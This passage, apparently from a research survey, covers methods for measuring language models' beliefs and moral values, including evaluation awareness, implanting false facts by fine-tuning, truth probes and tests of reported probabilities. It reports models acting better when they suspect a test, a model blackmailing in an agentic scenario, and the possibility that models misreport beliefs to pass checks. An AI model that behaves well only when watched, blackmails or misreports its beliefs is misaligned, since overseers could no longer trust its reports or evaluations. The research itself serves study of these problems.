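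While a model is reasoning, researchers can also insert or delete sentences that express suspicion of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which this changed how often models acted covertly, and another, by Knecht and colleagues, in which it had small effects at most on the answers of open-weight models. But the model may still recognize the test after the edit. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed all detectable suspicion from one model's reasoning, it still added the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests. For a smaller model, the difference was 65 points.

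Steering directly changes the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting a pattern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes a steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behavior. The model seems to have been behaving well because it suspected a test.

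Making a model less likely to suspect a test may also weaken its refusal norm, so a researcher could wrongly credit the whole change in refusals to belief. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when it mentioned a test, and held them at their ordinary levels. Stated suspicion almost vanished, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent on questions where the model voiced no suspicion with or without the intervention. Holding random neurons instead lowered that rate only to 54.5 percent. The loss of stated suspicion explained only 4 to 10 percent of the overall drop in refusals. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, and the rest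 from unstated awareness or other internal changes.

The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its limits. The same model might choose to push in the footbridge case if it suspects a logic exercise, but decline if it suspects a safety check.

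The clearest experiment would randomly vary the clues that the scenario is a test, keep the moral facts the same and confirm that the model's belief about this changed. Sutradhar and Roger tried something close to this with a version of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to accept facts in its prompt. Stating that the mailbox was a live corporate account had no clear effect on blackmail. The model blackmailed in 8 to 20 of 120 samples, depending on where the statement appeared, compared with 13 without it. But even without the statement, the model mentioned a test in only 5 of 120 samples, so there was little suspicion to remove.

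### Changing a belief by training

Developers can also try to change what a model believes before it reads the dilemma. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat an invented fact as common knowledge. The developers then train the target model to predict these texts, much as in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. They compared this method with persuasive system prompts and with direct edits to the model's parameters.

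One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether the model used this figure when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Direct edits mostly failed. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged, while models trained on documents usually kept them.

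The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

A thought experiment can require more than the shallower kind of acceptance, even when nobody argues with the respondent about the trolley. A request to kill someone is a good reason to look for a flaw in the story, so a model that drops a stated fact when challenged may also drop it in response to the dilemma itself.

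Because training a separate model for every fact is slow, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many facts. They put the relevant fact before each document, in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without citing the prompt on 86 percent of simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. A version trained on about 1,000 facts still asserted the false fact after two challenges in 47 percent of conversations. With this method, a researcher could vary a fact about trolleys without retraining, although the main results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

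### Reading belief from inside the model

A model might learn to talk as if a fact were true and still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe mostly classified the false claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. This is puzzling because the prompted beliefs had collapsed under pressure, and Sutradhar and Roger found internal signs that a model represented a prompted fact as false. The two teams used different models and tools, and Slocum's team had chosen the most effective of 20 prompts. Until someone explains the difference, a single internal measurement of this kind is weak evidence of what a model believes.

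In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the implanted falsehoods from the truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's original training data ended. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may be detecting something else. One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed.

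Critics have raised this problem for truth probes in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows only that the internal activity correlates with truth, so the model may be tracking something else that usually goes with it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) suggests this could be coherence or likelihood. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer in more capable models. Its probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

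*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that probes may measure a model's own judgment instead of the truth, and shows that this measurement predicts when the model will retract an answer. That would be an advantage for studying dilemmas, where a probe's errors about the world need not count against it. A more serious problem is that "the man's body stops the trolley" describes an invented event, so it is neither true nor false of the real world. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two categories, true and false, often classify statements that are neither with high confidence. Probes with a third category did much better, so they are probably the place to start when studying fiction.

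### Using an implanted fact to test a dilemma answer

If a model rarely chooses to push the man in the footbridge case, a researcher may suspect that it doubts pushing him would save the others. The researcher could train one copy of the model on documents about trolleys whose bumpers cut the power on contact with any obstacle, and another on similar documents about trolleys without them. Neither set would mention bridges, sacrifice or deaths. The researcher would then give both copies the same footbridge case, set on a line that uses the kind of trolley described in their documents.

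If the answer depends on belief, the first copy should push more often. The doubter described earlier gives the push a 40 percent chance of working and pushes 20 percent of the time. Full belief in the bumper would raise its push rate to 83 percent, and a partial change to *p* = 0.7 would raise it to 53 percent. The objector and the rule-follower were already sure the rescue would work, so their push rates would not change, and a flat result would not distinguish between them. A flat result would be evidence against the belief explanation only if answers to separate questions, such as how far a trolley travels after hitting a fallen branch, showed that the training had worked. A believable mechanism is important because training fails to implant some claims, and the direct claim that a human body can stop a heavy trolley may be one of them.

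The comparison should be between two trained copies, because training can change more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave invented ones a 1 percent chance of being real, while models trained on a single false fact gave them 34 percent on average. A model that has become more willing to accept invented things as real may also take the footbridge story more seriously, and that effect is separate from believing in the bumper.

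Training a model to accept facts in its prompt without mentioning their source can also change its moral choices. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 samples. After this training, which did not include the blackmail scenario, it did so in 33 of 240. A researcher who had implanted a fact about Kyle and compared only these two models could easily have credited the fact with the whole drop.

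## Asking a model for its beliefs and checking the report

A researcher can ask a model how likely it thinks a rescue is and use the answer as the missing number in the footbridge formula, but this works only if the model's choices depend on the probability it reports. A model could write "40 percent" because cautious passages about trolleys often contain numbers like that, and then choose on some other basis.

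In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether a reported probability can explain a model's decisions. They give the model a description of a case, such as a patient's age, sex and heart measurements, and ask for *p*, the probability that the patient has a certain disease. They ask for a decision, *a*, in a separate fresh context with the same description, so that the model can't choose a decision to fit the probability it reported. They then look up the true outcome θ, which the model never sees. It is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.

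Economists who study people's beliefs often pay them for accurate reports, on the assumption that people prefer more money to less. Nobody knows whether a model wants points or money, so Yamin and colleagues designed tests that work whatever it values. They assume only that it chooses roughly in line with some set of values. Formally, its choice probabilities *q* maximize

Σ_a q_a · EU(a) − C(q)

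where EU(a) is the expected utility of option *a* under the model's belief, and C is a convex penalty that makes the choices less than perfectly sharp. One version of C gives the logit rule used earlier for the footbridge. Others describe an agent with limited attention, or one that is unsure of its own utilities and prepares for the worst case.

### Does the decision contain information that the report leaves out?

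The first test is called sufficiency. Once we know the reported probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about the true outcome:

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 100 patients and recommends treatment for 40 of them. Thirty of the 100 turn out to have the disease. If the reported probabilities reflect all the model's information about the disease, about 30 percent of the 40, or 12 patients, should have it. If 24 of them have it instead, and only 6 of the other 60, the model evidently distinguished between the patients when making its recommendations, even though it gave them all the same probability.

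One measure of the failure's size is how much knowing the decision improves a prediction of the outcome. Predicting 30 percent for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). Predicting 60 percent for the treated patients and 10 percent for the others lowers the error by 29 percent, to 0.15.

This test assumes nothing about the model's preferences. A cautious doctor and a reckless one will treat different numbers of patients at the same probability of disease. But for either of them, the doctor's belief about that probability determines the expected value of each option, and therefore the chance of choosing it. Any remaining randomness in the choice doesn't depend on whether the patient is actually ill. The argument also holds for people who overweight small probabilities or fear losses more than they value gains, as long as the facts of the case affect their choices only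 through their beliefs.

### Do choices change with the reported belief?

A model could pass the first test by reporting random numbers and making random decisions. The second test, monotonicity, therefore checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two options, the chance of choosing a given one should always rise or always fall. With more options the test is less simple, because a middle option such as "refer to a specialist" can be chosen more often and then less often as the probability rises.

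Let d_a be the value of option *a* if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy. As *p* rises, the following index should not fall:

m(p) = Σ_a q_a(p) · d_a

The table shows an invented example, with *d* set to 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out.

| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Index m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
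| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.83 |

Deferral rises and then falls, but the index rises at both steps, so the model passes. If the model made the same choices at 80 percent as at 20 percent, no values of *d* could make the index rise twice.

The researchers don't need to know the true *d*, because a computer searches for the values that make the index rise most steadily and reports the smallest step, called γ. A positive γ means that the choices shift consistently at every step where they change, while a negative γ means that no values can explain the pattern.

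The search allows any values, so a doctor who diagnoses the disease less often when it is more likely would also pass the test, as someone who prefers to be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same limitation for inferring values from behavior in general. A researcher has to rule out such values by common sense.

### What passing both tests proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are all the data can test when nothing more is known about the model's values. If either fails, no agent of the kind they describe could hold the reported probabilities as its beliefs and make these decisions. If both hold, at least one such agent with those beliefs would produce the same combinations of reports, decisions and outcomes as the model.

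The second half of the theorem shows only that nobody could use these data to distinguish the model from that agent, not that the model is that agent. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failed attempt to refute the report. A sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass. The theorem also covers only the kind of case that the researchers tested, so a pass on heart patients doesn't extend to trolley problems.

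### Results on medical diagnosis

The experiment covered four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The cases for the two adult conditions came from health records and a survey, and the pediatric cases came from probability models built by a medical expert. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions each. The researchers asked each model whether it was able to decide and what it would decide if it had to, then combined the answers into three options: diagnose, rule out or defer.

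All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The next table shows how large the failures were, measured in the same way as the 29 percent in the invented example. It also shows the number of tasks on which γ was clearly positive, and two measures of stability explained below.

| Model | Average error reduction from knowing the decision | Tasks with clearly positive γ | Spread of repeated reports (points) | Difference under a scoring prompt (points) |
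|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 9.7 | 21.8 |

In half of the 16 combinations, the improvement in prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. In the worst case, Llama on diabetes, it was about 30 percent. Every model had trouble with heart disease, where the improvement averaged 16 percent. For these patients, a model's decisions often reflected something about their condition that its stated probability left out.

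Adjusting the reported probabilities to match the actual frequency of disease didn't fix the failures. This is unsurprising because the adjustment adds no information. If a model reports a 30 percent probability for two patients but would treat them differently, both will still have the same probability after any adjustment.

Some of the failures may come from noise rather than a hidden belief. When a model answered the same probability question again, its answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If its belief is 60 percent but it reports 50, a decision it makes in another conversation may still reflect the 60, so an observer could learn something from the decision that is missing from the report. Averaging several reports for each case would reduce this problem.

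The monotonicity results were better. γ was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations and statistically compatible with zero in 6. The only clear violation, by Llama on fever, was slight (−0.011). Llama's γ on crying infants was the highest of all (0.266), but the sufficiency test also found the most unreported information there. Llama's choices moved reliably with the number it reported, even though that number left out much of the information it was using. On diabetes, no model had a clearly positive γ. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both γ and the error reduction on that task were zero, as they would be if the model made the same decision about nearly every patient, leaving almost no variation for its reported beliefs to explain.

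### Does the report survive a different question?

If a number expresses a belief, it should stay about the same when the researcher asks for it in another way. Yamin and colleagues repeated the probability question with a notice that they would score the answer by its squared error. Someone with belief *b* who reports *p* expects a score of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

which is lowest when *p* equals *b*, so honesty is the best policy for anyone who cares about the score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the notice changed the reports by about as much as asking again did. Llama's reports changed by 22 points, whereas two independent answers with its usual spread would differ by about 14. Its number depended on the wording as well as on the patient.

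The probabilities a model reports for related events should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model thinks that the rails below the footbridge are as likely to be wet as dry, and that the push would work 20 percent of the time on wet rails and 60 percent on dry ones. It should give the push a 40 percent chance overall (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6). In the medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues compared each model's overall probability with the average of its probabilities for separate groups of patients. The mismatches were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No language model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can apparently act on its beliefs even if they don't obey the laws of probability.

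Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check many such relations at once. They treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculate how much a trader could win from it for certain. If a bet of size b_i on event *i* costs b_i · p_i, the guaranteed profit is

max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1

where M_ij is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the bets, and the minimum picks out the outcome that is worst for the trader. For instance, a model may say in separate conversations that after the push there is a 70 percent chance that all five people survive and a 50 percent chance that at least one of them dies. The trader sells half a unit of each bet for 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and has to pay out 0.50 whatever happens, for a certain profit of 0.10. The profit is zero only if the probabilities are consistent with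 each other.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about a stock's return the next day, using a separate conversation for each of 14 related events. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002 per unit bet for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Linking the events across two stocks or several days made the answers less coherent, and adding irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. Moral dilemmas usually have both linked events and vivid details, which is a reason to check coherence on the dilemma itself. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, so a model could pass the check while being certain, for example, that a human body would stop a trolley.

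### Betting against a stated belief

Other researchers have told models what to aim for and compared their actions with their reported beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 for the probability of events listed on a forecasting site. They then gave each model $100, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model made more than 79 percent of its bets in the direction its own probability favored, and the GPT models often made less than half of theirs that way. When told to maximize the logarithm of their money, most models placed bets that were further from the best bets, given their stated beliefs, than not betting would have been.

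The researchers had first checked that the models understood the task by offering bets on a fair coin at odds of 25 or 75 percent. Six of the seven always chose the right side. But this check can't detect the likely mistake of simply betting on the more likely outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A model that made this mistake would bet on an event it thought was 60 percent likely even at a market price of 70, when it should bet against it.

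Seeing the market price could also have changed the models' beliefs. That would explain small bets better than bets on the wrong side, because a model whose estimate moves from 80 percent partway toward a market price of 50 percent should still bet on the event.

Pal and colleagues found weaker mismatches in other tests. When models could look up the answer to a trivia question, they were only moderately more likely to do so when their confidence was low. When a user objected to an answer, models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in. Well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, were hardly more consistent than the others. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual questions may fail to capture the belief a model acts on, or that the model may have no single stable belief, and they think both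 contribute.

Their comparison of ways to measure confidence doesn't settle which method is best. Sampling a model's answer repeatedly predicted its behavior better than asking it to state its confidence as a number, with average consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, they used sampling only when a user challenged the model and asked for a number only in the betting and lookup tasks, so the difference in scores may come from the tasks.

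Newer models do better when the decision is simple. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent choices in three forms. They told a model to act if the probability was at least 33.3 percent, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weak models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the instructed threshold in each form. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted their other answers more than 90 percent as well as all of those answers combined did. In a version of the sufficiency test, the most capable models' violations averaged less than 5 percent of the outcome's base rate. This is fairly strong evidence that asking such models for a number works on factual cases.

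Small models can fail in two ways that a wrong final answer doesn't distinguish: their belief may change when the stakes appear, or they may misapply the stakes to an unchanged belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separate these by asking for a probability twice, once from the evidence alone and again, in a new conversation, together with the decision. The model should act when its probability reaches

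p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of acting unnecessarily and c_FN the cost of failing to act when needed. If supporting a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100 and missing one who drops out costs 1,000, the threshold is 9.1 percent. The six small models changed their probabilities once the costs appeared, and also made decisions that contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Training them on examples that kept the original belief and applied the costs correctly made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects outside the training data.

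The first kind of failure is especially relevant to moral cases, where a model, like a person, may give a lower estimate because the act is repugnant. Asking first about a sandbag as heavy as the man, with nobody's life at stake, would show whether the estimate falls when the man replaces it.

A model can also report a sensible belief and fail to act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering questions when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty and declining would have scored better. A researcher who saw only their choices might conclude that the models placed no value on avoiding the penalty.

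Agents that work through several steps show a related gap between what they report and what they do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed 682 cases where an agent's preferred action changed, and checked six reports about the state of its environment each time. A report went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. Agents often switched from the best action to a worse one while all six reports stayed correct. Confidence in the reports may still have changed when their correctness did not, and the reports helped a little in predicting when an agent was about to choose badly.

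What a confidence report measures is also uncertain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question, stated their confidence and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. If the same happens in dilemmas, "40 percent" could partly express reluctance to recommend the push. The report would then predict the choice very well because it already reflected some of the values that the researcher wanted to keep out of it.

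### Checking beliefs about an imaginary trolley

The sufficiency test doesn't work for the footbridge dilemma, because it compares a model's decisions with true outcomes, and a hypothetical has none. The dilemma stipulates that pushing the man always stops the trolley, but this can't replace outcome data, because a decision can't carry information about something that never varies. A researcher could test the same model on records of real railway accidents, but a pass there would support its reports about the footbridge only by analogy.

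Testing monotonicity requires only the model's reports and choices. A researcher could write 50 versions of the case that don't say whether the push would work, varying the trolley's speed, the slope of the track and the weight of the man's backpack but keeping the number of people the same. For each version, the model would estimate the chance that the push works in one fresh context and say whether to push in another. If it cares about saving the five, it should choose to push more often as the reported chance rises. A flat rate would not violate monotonicity, but it would mean that this belief isn't affecting the answer. This could happen because the model follows an absolute prohibition on using people or because it was trained to answer "no".

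A model wouldn't fail the test either if a trained "no" replaced only some of its answers. The rule-follower described earlier has a maximum push rate, but its rate still rises with the chance of success. The test checks the reported belief and can't show that the rest of the answer comes from values.

Comparing the versions can also partly substitute for a test of sufficiency. If the physical details affect the model's choices only by changing its belief about the rescue, they should not help predict those choices once the reported chance is known. If the model reports a 40 percent chance both for a slow trolley on a steep track and for a fast trolley on level ground, but chooses to push far more often in the first case, its report has probably left something out. However, noise in the reports can produce the same pattern, and so can a morally relevant detail, such as a backpack that makes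 the man look like a traveler with a family waiting for him.

A researcher can also check whether the model's beliefs agree across tasks by asking how many deaths to expect after the push, whether a railway engineer should rely on an obstacle of that weight, or which side of a bet to take. A model that gives the push a 40 percent chance of working in the moral question but tells the engineer to count on the obstacle has no single belief to put into the formula. Wilder raises the possibility that different prompts bring out different personas, each with its own beliefs. An engineering question might then reveal what the model expects as an engineer, which may differ from what it expects when giving moral advice. The safest comparison keeps the role and the story the same and changes only the question.

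Even a model that passes all of these checks may report the wrong number. Yamin and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to distort its stated probabilities systematically. Suppose developers have taught a model to sound doubtful about violent rescues, so it halves every probability before reporting it. The order of the reports stays the same and no information is lost, so both of the original tests would give the same results as for an honest model. But if the model reports 40 percent when it believes 80, a researcher who trusts the report will greatly underestimate how strongly it objects to using people.

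Questions with a stated threshold could reveal the distortion. If this model were told to sound an alarm when the trolley has at least a 60 percent chance of stopping, it would sound the alarm, even though it had reported a 40 percent chance. This check, too, would fail if a model applied the same distortion when deciding whether to sound the alarm.

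## Estimating value weights from choices and reported beliefs

If a model's reported probabilities are good enough to use, researchers can combine them with its choices to estimate how heavily it weighs each outcome. Yamin and colleagues do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four diagnoses and four models as in their tests of reported beliefs. They again ask for the probability of disease and the decision in separate, fresh contexts. They then compute the weight on each kind of error that best explains the decisions, given the reported probabilities.

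### From decisions to cost ratios

The model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_D the cost of deferring, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. If the model gives the disease a probability *p*, the expected costs are

- diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP
- rule out: p · c_FN
- defer: c_D

Suppose that the probability of disease, *p*, is 0.3, and that the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferring. The expected loss is then 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.5 for ruling out and 0.6 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the loss for deferring is 0.8 instead, the model should diagnose the disease, even though the patient is probably healthy.

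A researcher can also infer a model's value weights from its choices. If deferring is 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, a perfectly consistent model rules out the disease below a probability of 12 percent, diagnoses it above 40 percent and defers in between. These two switch points are enough to recover the weights. At 40 percent, diagnosing and deferring are equally good, so deferring must be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At 12 percent, ruling out and deferring are equally good, so a missed illness must be 0.6 / 0.12 = 5 times as bad as a false alarm. This is possible because the probability varies from patient to patient and the model reports it. In the footbridge case, where only the number of people on the track varied, the researcher could recover only the ratio (1 + *k*)/*p*.

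Real models don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues use a logit model with three options:

Pr(a) = exp(−L_a / τ) / Σ exp(−L_a′ / τ)

Here L_a is the expected cost of option *a*, the sum runs over all three options, and τ is the amount of noise (the inverse of the sharpness *b* in the footbridge formula). In the example with a deferral cost of 0.6, a model with τ = 1 defers 43 percent of the time, diagnoses the disease 39 percent of the time and rules it out 18 percent of the time. With τ = 0.1, it defers 73 percent of the time and almost never rules out the disease. The fitted costs are those that make the observed decisions most probable. As with the footbridge, the choices identify only relative weights, so Yamin and colleagues set τ to 1 and interpret only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP.

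A logit model will produce weights for any set of choices, including circular ones. If a language model chooses lying over stealing, stealing over breaking a promise, and breaking a promise over lying, all equally firmly, the fitted weights will be equal, which a researcher could mistake for indifference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for this by giving models pairwise trade-offs between moral violations and checking whether any ranking could explain the choices. Most sets of choices supported only weak or unstable rankings. Pooling a model's answers across sets, as researchers often do, produced an orderly ranking that matched none of the individual sets. It is therefore worth checking each set for a stable order before fitting weights.

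### Fitted costs and reported costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly for the three costs, once for the diagnosis in general and once for each patient in a sample. The table shows how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost, according to the costs it reported or the costs fitted to its decisions. For the last two columns, the researchers added a probability to the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

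| Model | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs | Fitted, true probability supplied | Fitted, model's own estimate supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% |

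The fitted weights usually describe the decisions much better than the reported weights do. All four models gave a missed illness more weight relative to a false alarm in their reports than in their decisions. But the comparison favors the fitted weights, since they were fitted to these same decisions. Even so, they matched fewer decisions than one of the reported sets in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis, which can happen because the fit maximizes the probability of the decisions and not the number of matches.

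The wording may also explain some of the mismatch. The researchers asked what the costs "should be", and the general version of the question was about designing a clinical decision support system. A model, like a doctor, could recommend one set of costs for such a system and use another in its own decisions. The researchers also described deferring in this question as sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision prompt they asked only whether the model could make a decision.

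A high match rate can be weak evidence that the fitted costs are right. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the reported costs matched none of the decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent. The earlier tests suggested that this model made the same decision about nearly every patient. If that decision was to defer, any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring would match almost all of them. When the researchers supplied the true probability, the match rate fell to 83 percent, perhaps because the decisions varied more. A better benchmark for the fitted costs would be the match rate from always predicting the model's most common decision.

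Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could distort the fitted costs. When they added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2 percent. These small changes suggest that random error is not a serious problem, although a model whose decisions hardly depend on the probability would also produce them. Systematic error is more serious. If the consistent model in the example reported half of every probability it believed, its switch points would appear to be 6 and 20 percent. The researcher would conclude that deferring costs 0.8 and a missed illness costs 13.3, when the true figures are 0.6 and 5.

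### Changing a belief can change the fitted values

Giving the models a probability made their decisions more consistent, but they also deferred less, so the fitted cost of deferring rose. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from another conversation. If a model already held that belief and used it to decide, being given the number should not have changed its decisions.

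The models may have treated the number as an outside expert's estimate, since the prompt described it as "estimated" by someone. Some of the new decisiveness may also come from copying the example reply that the published prompts include to show the correct format. The example in the ordinary decision prompt is a reply that the model cannot decide, whereas the example in the prompts that supply a probability is a reply that it can.

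The researchers then tested whether they could change the model's beliefs and values independently. They either stated a set of costs in the prompt or supplied the true probability of disease, and measured how much this reduced the losses from the model's decisions. They compared these reductions with those of a simulated rational agent that started with the model's reported beliefs and fitted costs.

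| Added to the prompt | Changed in the simulated agent | Correlation with the actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to the stated ones | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to those refitted after prompting | 0.91 |
| True probability | Belief, to the true probability | −0.26 |
| True probability | Belief, to the true probability, and costs, to those refitted after prompting | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 means stating costs helped more where replacing the model's costs should have helped more. The correlation is only moderate because the models often adopted the stated costs imperfectly. GPT-5 with high reasoning came closest to the stated ratios most often, Llama was the most likely to overshoot them, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Using the costs each model actually adopted raises the correlation to 0.91.

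The result was different when the prompt supplied a probability. If the prompt had changed only the model's belief, the simulated agent with the true probability and the old costs should have predicted the improvement, but its predictions were slightly worse than useless (−0.26). They became fairly good only when the researchers also updated the costs, which suggests that the prompt changed how the model decided as well as what it believed.

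The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted the new costs to the same decisions they then predicted. These correlations show that the logit model can describe the decisions after prompting. Only the correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 come from predictions made without using those decisions.

Stating costs can affect reported beliefs too. When the researchers included the costs in the question about probability, GPT-5's answers changed no more than they normally do when the same question is repeated. Llama's changed by more than that, and also did so when a notice announced a scoring rule.

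These results complicate the study of dilemmas. A researcher who writes "the push has a 90 percent chance of working" may hope to change *p* without changing *k*, the weight against using the man as a means. If the number also makes the model more decisive or more likely to calculate, the fitted *k* will change too. The researcher should therefore refit *k* after every change to the stated facts.

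### Is deferring cheap, or is it a habit?

In the ordinary prompt, some models deferred about almost every patient, and their estimated penalty for deferring was near zero. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a preference against wrong diagnoses strong enough to make deferring the default. But developers also train models to avoid diagnosing patients, and a trained norm of deferring would produce the same data.

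The two explanations can be mathematically identical, as they were for a trained leaning toward "no" on the footbridge. Suppose that an agent with a default policy, of the kind Yamin and colleagues describe, has a deferral cost of 0.8 and noise of τ = 0.1, and that its default is to defer 90 percent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other options. The default makes deferring more attractive by

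τ · ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 0.1 × 2.89 = 0.29

so the agent makes exactly the same choices as one that has no default and a deferral cost of 0.51. For the patient with a 30 percent chance of disease, it defers 87 percent of the time. Without the default, it would defer only 27 percent of the time and would usually diagnose the disease.

If a model defers on every patient, its decisions contain no information about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. The fitted ratio of these two weights then depends on how the fitting software searches for a solution.

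Some evidence favors a trained norm as the explanation for deferral. Giving a model its own estimate reduced deferral, even though it added no medical facts. The norm is unlikely to be completely rigid, since stating a cost for deferring usually moved the fitted ratio in the right direction. It might be looser, such as avoiding a diagnosis unless the prompt supplies numbers. The models may also have taken "Can you make a decision?" as asking whether the evidence was sufficient, in which case "no" is a reasonable answer and is little evidence of how the models weigh costs.

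Researchers could estimate c_FN/c_FP only from the model's answers about what it would decide if it had to, which would reduce the influence of a habit of deferring on the ratio. In the example, the model should switch from ruling out to diagnosing at a probability of 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. They could also vary what happens when the model defers. A model that weighs the consequences of deferring should defer less often when the patient would go home untested than when a specialist is immediately available.

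### Do models know their own weights?

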